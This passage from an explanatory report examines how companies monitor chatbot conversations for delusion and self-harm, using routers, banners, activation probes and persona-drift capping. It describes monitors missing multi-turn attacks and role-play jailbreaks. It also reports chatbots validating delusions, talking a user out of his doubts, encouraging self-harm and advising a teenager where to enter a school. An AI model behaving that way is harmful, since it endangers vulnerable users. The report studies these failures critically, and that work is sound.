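OpenAI also uses monitoring to decide which model replies. ChatGPT has a router, software that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the router would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

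Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from later that month in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decides separately for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. In early October, OpenAI said it would send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, instead, according to a statement quoted in BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) listed the rerouting among the changes the company had made by the end of October.

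None of these announcements gives error rates for the router. The Decoder reported that prompts about ChatGPT's persona or awareness also triggered a switch. Some users found this patronising and objected that OpenAI didn't explain when or why it happened.

Routing helps only if the replacement model behaves better in the middle of a conversation. It would normally receive the earlier replies as its own turns, and the models that Nicholls and colleagues tested responded very differently to such a history, so the choice of replacement matters. Routing each message separately can also miss gradual harm. The router might switch models when Tomas mentions his lost sleep, then return him to the original model when he makes a calm, practical request for a letter.

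Anthropic describes its self-harm monitor as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. The monitor does not change the chatbot's reply. If it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the system also covers users who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm.

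Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* states that a separate detection system, not Claude, displays the helpline banner. The company would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss a person who could use it. That justifies a low threshold for showing the banner, because a novelist who triggers it by mistake can dismiss it in a second, with no consequences for their account. The same threshold would be a poor choice for a monitor that locked accounts or called the police.

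After the banner appears, it doesn't return for about two hours. If a novelist dismisses it and then starts to write about her own plans, she would have to rely on Claude's replies for a referral during that time. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates the detection system, but the protocol gives no figures for missed cases or wrong flags.

### Reading activations with a probe

Unlike the monitors described so far, which read text, a probe reads the activations that the chatbot's model computes as it processes the text. At each layer of the model, every token has a list of activations. A simple probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, the score is 1 − 1 + 3, or 3. Real lists contain thousands of numbers. The probe then combines the scores for all the tokens, and software compares the result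 with a threshold.

Developers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. Running the probe takes very little extra computation, because the chatbot already computes the activations to reply.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. These requests are misuse by the user rather than conversational harm, but the work is still relevant to monitoring conversations because the team tested the probes on very long inputs and on attacks that develop over several turns, and Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

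The table's first two columns cover prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last two columns cover attacks that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious, and harmless conversations about security. The last two rows show ordinary language models that read the text and gave a verdict.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
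|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Probe, highest running average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 75% |
| Probe chosen by the team | 3% | 1% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 0.2% | 21% | 13% |

A simple average almost always misses a malicious request inside a long input, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweigh it. Taking the highest value of a running average fixes this but flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The team's chosen probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. It worked well on long inputs despite being trained only on short ones. Training another probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

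The chosen probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. One reason is that the team set the threshold to avoid bothering ordinary users, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The false alarm rates in the last column are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the set had only 61 harmless conversations, so the difference between 8% and 11% would be two conversations.

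Probes and language models worked best together. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that such a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Anthropic has built a similar system against misuse of Claude. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computation. In an earlier Anthropic comparison, a method that needed only one extra layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%. Anthropic cautioned that attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to the one-layer method.

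It's unclear how well these designs would work on a delusional spiral. Searching for the worst ten tokens makes sense when an attacker has hidden a malicious request in a long document, but no ten tokens in Tomas's conversation contain the problem. But the model computes each token's activations from all the text before it, so the activations during the sixth reply could reflect the lost sleep and the untested ratios. A developer could test this by training a probe on labelled conversations. Basu and colleagues' medical probe may have relied on style, so the test would need harmless conversations written in the same style as the harmful ones.

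### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activations in a way that is more relevant to conversational harm, to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. A language model can play many characters, and post-training teaches it to play a helpful assistant by default. The paper examines whether that character has a recognisable position in the activations and whether some conversations push the model away from it. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme.

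The researchers instructed three open models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each model, they averaged the activations for every role it had played convincingly. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average activations for the model's normal answers, which gave a direction they called the Assistant Axis. Activations measure high along this direction when the model behaves as it usually does and low when it behaves like another character. Unlike the Gemini probes, this method required no examples labelled as harmful.

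Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reading, so the drift did not simply accumulate over the conversation. Messages that lowered the reading included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience. Technical questions, editing and requests for a well-defined task kept it high. This makes it less surprising that OpenAI's router reacted to questions about ChatGPT's awareness.

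A low reading doesn't necessarily mean harm. In one experiment, the team put a model into a role and then asked for something dangerous, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The further the role took the model from the assistant, the more often it tended to comply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the model complied more often as the demon. A monitor using only this reading could flag people for grieving or writing fiction.

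It could also miss Tomas's conversation. In most of his messages he asks about tides and numbers, and in the last he requests a letter. Messages of these kinds kept the models in their usual character, and a model can write "I have identified a harmonic law of the Earth" while still acting as a polite, competent assistant.

The team also used the axis to change how the models behaved. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum reading and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

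h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading, and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. A reading of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. A reading of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, and subtracting −2v raises the reading to 5. The correction worked best when the team applied it to several neighbouring layers at once.

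Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in a test of misuse, where jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measured creative writing, which a restriction on playing characters would be most likely to damage. The chosen minimum was close to the average reading for normal answers, which suggests that capping also adjusts many replies that have not drifted.

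The evidence on conversational harm consists of three case studies. In one, a simulated user came to believe he was discovering a new form of AI consciousness and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen 3 32B told him, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." When the team replayed his messages with capping, the model was more reserved and no longer supported the delusion. In the second, Qwen had promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. With capping, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised a sign of serious distress.

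Three replayed conversations are too few to estimate a success rate. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones and didn't use hidden reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies could use the reading to measure drift during live conversations, but they didn't test it as a monitor, so its false positive rate on ordinary emotional conversations is unknown.

### How the methods compare

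Text classifiers and probes are independent of the chatbot in different ways. A text classifier has its own weights, so it doesn't automatically share the chatbot's mistakes, and a company can keep it when it replaces the chatbot. A probe doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes about itself, but it does depend on the activations of one particular model, so the company has to retrain or at least recheck it when that model changes.

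| | Self-check | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | The transcript, usually as text in a fresh context | One message, an exchange or the whole conversation | The chatbot's activations as it processes the conversation |
| Added cost | High: a second pass by the full model | Moderate: about 25% more computation in Anthropic's comparison, less for a very small classifier | Very low: the activations already exist |
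| Independence from the chatbot | Low: the same model makes both judgements | High: a separate model | Mixed: tied to the chatbot's model but not to its written answers |
| Known failure | The chatbot may ignore a correct assessment, or the model may miss the same problem twice | Misses harm spread over several messages if it reads them singly | Can fail on inputs unlike its training examples, such as long or multi-turn ones |

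These differences are the reason to combine methods, as Google and Anthropic have done against misuse. A probe could screen every turn for signs of a delusional spiral, and a stronger model could read the few conversations it flagged. The second reading adds less protection if both systems learned from the same labels. Suppose a developer trains the probe on verdicts from an LLM judge that misclassifies the third reply to Tomas as ordinary encouragement. The probe would learn not to flag such replies, so the judge would never receive his conversation, and if it did, it would probably make the same mistake again.

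## False alarms, missed cases and what follows a flag

Severe cases are so rare that a monitor can classify almost every conversation correctly and still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose a company checks 1.3 million conversations and 1,000 of them are severe cases, which is roughly the rate of severe reality distortion that Anthropic's researchers found in conversations with Claude. Assume too that the monitor catches 95% of the severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. These two percentages don't describe any real product.

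The monitor then flags 950 severe cases and 12,990 other conversations, so only about 7% of its flags are right. If the company cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, the wrong flags fall to 1,299 and about 42% of its flags are right. Either way, the monitor misses 50 severe cases.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are severe cases), s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. Here b is 1,000 in 1.3 million, or about 0.077%. For half the flags to be right, f would have to be about 0.073%, which is one wrong flag for every 1,370 or so harmless conversations.

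Even a false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. In the Stanford check, the annotator wrongly flagged 30 (nearly 12%) of the 255 random messages in which the human majority found nothing. Those messages came from people in a spiral, so the rate for ordinary users could be lower. Moore and colleagues think their tool could help companies monitor safety live, but warn that doing this accurately without many false positives "remains a challenge".

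A much larger share of the same monitor's flags would be right where the pattern is common. If 8% of conversations contained it, 89% of the flags would be right. Anthropic's researchers rated about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle at least moderate for some kind of distortion. But moderate cases are harder to tell from harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 1% would be harder to achieve. A company that monitored only conversations on personal subjects would also miss Tomas, whose conversations are mostly about tides.

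### Repeated checks and second readers

These figures assume one check per conversation. If the monitor runs after every turn, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 20-turn conversation has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one. But the checks read mostly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be between 1% and 18%. False alarms also add up across a user's conversations. At 0.1% per conversation, someone who has 100 harmless conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

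A company could instead wait for two flags before it acts. If the errors were independent, two checks would both flag 90% of the severe cases but only 0.01% of the others, and 87% of the double flags would be right. The real improvement would be smaller, because a novelist's dialogue that triggers the first check will probably trigger the second. The second flag may also come too late. If the monitor flagged Tomas's conversation at the fourth and fifth turns, the company could still act before he gave notice at the warehouse, but not if the flags came at the fifth and sixth.

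A second reader, whether a stronger model or a person, helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first reader. In the last two rows of this table, the second reader is assumed to confirm 90% of the severe cases it receives.

| Monitor | Severe cases flagged | Other conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 12,990 | 7% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 1,299 | 42% |
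| Wrongly flags 1%, and the second reader confirms 5% of the false alarms | 855 | 650 | 57% |
| Wrongly flags 1%, and the second reader confirms 40% of the false alarms | 855 | 5,196 | 14% |

In both of those rows, missed severe cases rise from 50 to 145. A human second reader who spends ten minutes on each flag would need about 2,320 hours, or 58 working weeks, to read all 13,940.

Outsiders can't replace these assumptions with measurements unless companies share their data. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymised records of both confirmed harm and borderline cases, where the conversation looked worrying but nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially useful for estimating false alarms.

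### What a transcript cannot show

Even a very good monitor would make some errors, because the text doesn't always show what the writer means. If Tomas wrote "clearly I am the new Newton", he could be laughing at himself or completely serious. Moore and colleagues point out that people also use many euphemisms for suicide, which a monitor can mistake for ordinary remarks.

Fiction is also difficult to monitor because a delusion can begin as a story. One participant in the Stanford study began by writing stories with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A monitor would have missed the start of that delusion if it ignored fiction, but it would flag many novelists if it treated fiction as sincere.

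Moore and colleagues quote the standard American psychiatric manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change "in light of conflicting evidence". By that definition, a woman who writes that God has called her to leave her job isn't necessarily deluded, however strange the claim sounds. That depends on how she responds to evidence against it, and a chatbot that always agrees never gives her any. Similarly, Tomas's transcript doesn't show how he would respond to a challenge, because the chatbot explains away the only one, his sister's doubt, before he has to answer it.

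Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. An agitated, rigid user and a calm one who is open to doubt may write similar messages. Morrin, who works on psychosis at King's College London, adds that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while people whose thoughts seem cut off from reality may be no danger to anyone. A monitor that looks for strange language will therefore flag some people who are safe and miss some who are at risk.

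Harm can also develop without any unsafe text, through compulsive use, lost sleep or withdrawal from other people. A company could look for some of these signs in the times and lengths of conversations, but they too are ambiguous. A message at four in the morning would be a warning sign for many users, but someone who works nights might be sending it on a lunch break.

### Judging the whole course of a conversation

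Morrin mainly proposes judging how a whole conversation develops, because most safety tests cover only one reply or a few turns. Morrin recommends recording when the first warning sign appears, how the user's certainty changes, what happens when someone challenges a belief, and whether the chatbot keeps offering help after its first attempt.

For Tomas, this would mean comparing his second message, when he is curious about a coincidence, with his sixth, when he wants to warn a national agency. The comparison would help distinguish him from someone who has calmly held an unusual belief for years.

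But tracking the course of a conversation still means studying only text, so Morrin also wants researchers to study the people. After a short conversation, participants could report how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are, and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then track their sleep and behaviour. With consent, they could also link donated transcripts to health records to see how often conversations of a given kind precede a hospital admission or self-harm. Without such data, even careful human labels measure only how worrying a conversation looks. Morrin's article sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a monitor, so it doesn't show how many false alarms this approach would avoid.

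### Responses within the conversation

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what it does after a flag. In the first example, there are 12,990 false alarms and 950 correct flags, or nearly 14 false alarms for each correct flag. Responding to these flags does more good than harm only if the average benefit in a severe case is more than about 14 times the average harm of a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the benefit only has to be more than about 1.4 times the harm.

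The mildest response to a flag is for the software to instruct the chatbot to be less enthusiastic and to check claims before building on them. This is easy to justify even when most flags are wrong, because a wrongly flagged user, such as an amateur astronomer with a real discovery, would lose little from a more careful reply. However, the open models in *Lost in Delusion* often continued to go along with a delusion after such instructions.

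An open question can go further, because the answer may add information missing from the transcript. The chatbot could ask Tomas what result would convince him that the matches were a coincidence. If he proposed a fair test, it would show he was still open to evidence. If he said nothing could convince him, the company would have more reason to take the flag seriously. Answering would take someone wrongly flagged only a few seconds. But the question helps only if the chatbot deals honestly with the answer. Allan Brooks repeatedly raised doubts about his own theory, and ChatGPT talked him out of them.

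A break could help someone who has hardly slept. The chatbot can suggest one, or the company can impose one. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in a long conversation with a journalist, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions. A cap doesn't depend on a monitor, so it can't single anyone out by mistake, but it interrupts every long conversation, including harmless ones.

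Ending a conversation abruptly is riskier when someone is in distress. Morrin compares a chatbot's sudden refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the session becomes difficult. Psychotherapy that ends early is associated with worse outcomes. Studies of crisis lines show that people often improve during a supportive call, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt this improvement. As Morrin acknowledges, this research is about human helpers and doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. It still gives companies a reason to test their rules before assuming that a refusal is safe.

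Showing a helpline number interrupts the user only slightly and may help someone whom the chatbot has failed. When users in the Stanford logs expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. A helpline banner from a separate system would have appeared whatever the chatbot wrote.

Moore and colleagues doubt that helpline numbers work for everyone, because many of their participants were in crisis repeatedly. This is weak evidence against helplines, since people who had received effective help early would be less likely to join a study of chatbot harm. A stronger objection is that the resource has to fit the problem. Tomas has not mentioned suicide, and if the chatbot answered his request for a letter about tides with a suicide helpline number, he might feel insulted and pay less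 attention to the next warning.

There is little evidence on how users react to these responses. The complaints about Anthropic's reminder and OpenAI's router came from people annoyed enough to write about them, so they can't show what most users thought. Morrin warns that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive or rigid and drive people away. Some might move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Morrin proposes supervised experiments to compare levels of sycophancy and ways of ending a conversation, and to measure what happens to the participants.

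### Bringing in another person

A human reviewer can notice a joke or a story that a classifier has misread, but still has only the text. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct users who want to hurt themselves towards help, and sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a plan to hurt someone else. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes OpenAI's description of the reviewers as a small team trained on its usage policies. That training suits reviewing threats, but Tomas has broken no rule, so a reviewer who checked his conversation against the policies would probably close the case.

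Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join the chat themselves. A trained person could ask Tomas how long he had gone without sleep and notice how he answered, which no reader of a finished transcript can do. Nobody has shown that users would welcome this, and a stranger joining a private conversation could confirm the fears of someone who already felt watched, as three of the 19 participants in the Stanford study did.

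Some users might prefer to name a trusted contact in advance for the company to alert after a serious flag. Tomas could name his sister, who could visit him and already suspects that the pattern is a coincidence. But an alert would reveal something about his private conversations, and a mistaken one could damage their relationship. Even if he had agreed to the arrangement on a calm day, he might not want her to know now.

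The person a company alerts may also be part of the user's delusion. Morrin describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. He believed she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him, and ChatGPT had appeared to agree at several points. If a company had sent his mother an alert and he had found out, he might have taken it as proof. A reviewer would have to check what the user had been saying about a person before contacting them.

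### The flag before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Contacting the police is the most serious response. OpenAI considered it in June 2025, after Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged her messages and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, because the messages did not meet OpenAI's standard for a referral, which is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

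OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. According to Mother Jones (2026), the victims were two members of her family and five children and an educator at a secondary school. Police found her dead at the school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its systems had detected the account in June 2025.

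The monitor had flagged the messages, and the people who read them disagreed about what they meant. A standard that requires imminent danger is hard to apply to a transcript that doesn't show when, or whether, its author will act. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account, but she still had access to ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

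Plaintiffs in the lawsuits covered by OPB allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a police referral, but were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy. If the plaintiffs are right, the decision depended partly on people whose job was to protect the company's reputation. The Wall Street Journal had also reported earlier that employees asked for a referral and leaders refused.

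Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since said it would refer the same account to the police today.

It isn't clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report about her messages might have led them to act again.

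Deciding where the threshold should be requires looking beyond a single disaster to other cases, including those where no harm followed. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff went through about ten cases to decide on their criteria. OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Investigators wanted many more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

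Two of the cases involved school shootings. OpenAI had contacted the police about a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning one. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play an attack on his own school for hours at a time. He had uploaded photographs of himself holding a gun and a map of the building, and ChatGPT advised him where to enter. Employees know of no violence by him since.

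That outcome doesn't prove that OpenAI was right about the Texas teenager, and Tumbler Ridge doesn't prove that it should report everyone who describes a shooting. The label "role-play" is weak evidence that a conversation is harmless when the map shows a real school. ChatGPT could have stopped playing along whether or not OpenAI referred the case to the police.

OpenAI argues for restraint because an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family. The harm can be much worse when the person is in a delusional crisis. Morrin cites a 25-year-old man with a diagnosis of schizophrenia who died in a "suicide by cop" after ChatGPT had encouraged his anger at OpenAI. Preventing a mass shooting would justify many mistaken visits, but it wouldn't justify sending police to everyone the monitor flags. A company should have much stronger evidence before calling the police than before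 showing a helpline banner.

### The privacy objection

Each false alarm that reaches a reviewer means a stranger reads a private conversation without good cause, which would happen 12,990 times in the first example. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and Al-Sibai reports that many users were furious to learn that OpenAI might pass conversations to the police. Online anger doesn't show how common the objection is. But if people expect someone to read what they write, those at greatest risk may say less, making it harder for both the chatbot and the monitor to detect a problem.

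One reply is that the company's computers already process every message to produce an answer, so an automatic check exposes nothing to another person. This argument works well for responses within the conversation, such as a more careful answer or a banner. It is weaker for automatic checks in general, because the company may keep a record of the flag, and a record that someone seemed suicidal or deluded is sensitive even if nobody reads the conversation. It doesn't apply once a reviewer opens the transcript.

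OpenAI replies that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that police can cause. The principle is reasonable, but users can't judge how well the company applies it without knowing how many conversations its reviewers read and how many flags are wrong.

People already read ChatGPT conversations for other reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found from leaked documents that human readers review users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the chats contain sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. Because OpenAI already has people reading chats, it is harder for the company to cite privacy as a reason not to look at dangerous conversations. That doesn't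 give it permission to look at more of them, since a user who accepts having chats read to improve the models hasn't agreed to have them read for signs of danger.

A company can reduce the intrusion by hiding the user's identity from the first reviewer. Morrin recommends similar protections for research, including storing identifying details separately, strictly limiting access, and using as little data as possible. A reviewer could assess Tomas's six turns without his name or address. Only someone who had to contact his sister or send help would need to know who he was.

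### What the law requires companies to detect

Legal duties to detect harm in conversations have so far centred on suicide and self-harm. California's Senate Bill 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions requires a similar referral and reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts. Neither law requires a company to detect sycophancy or a delusional spiral, so neither would require it to detect anything in Tomas's conversation.

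American officials have asked for more than these laws require. Moore and colleagues note that in December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". China's draft rules on human-like AI services, published the same month, would have created a much broader duty to detect. The draft called on providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and to have a person take over when a user explicitly spoke of suicide.
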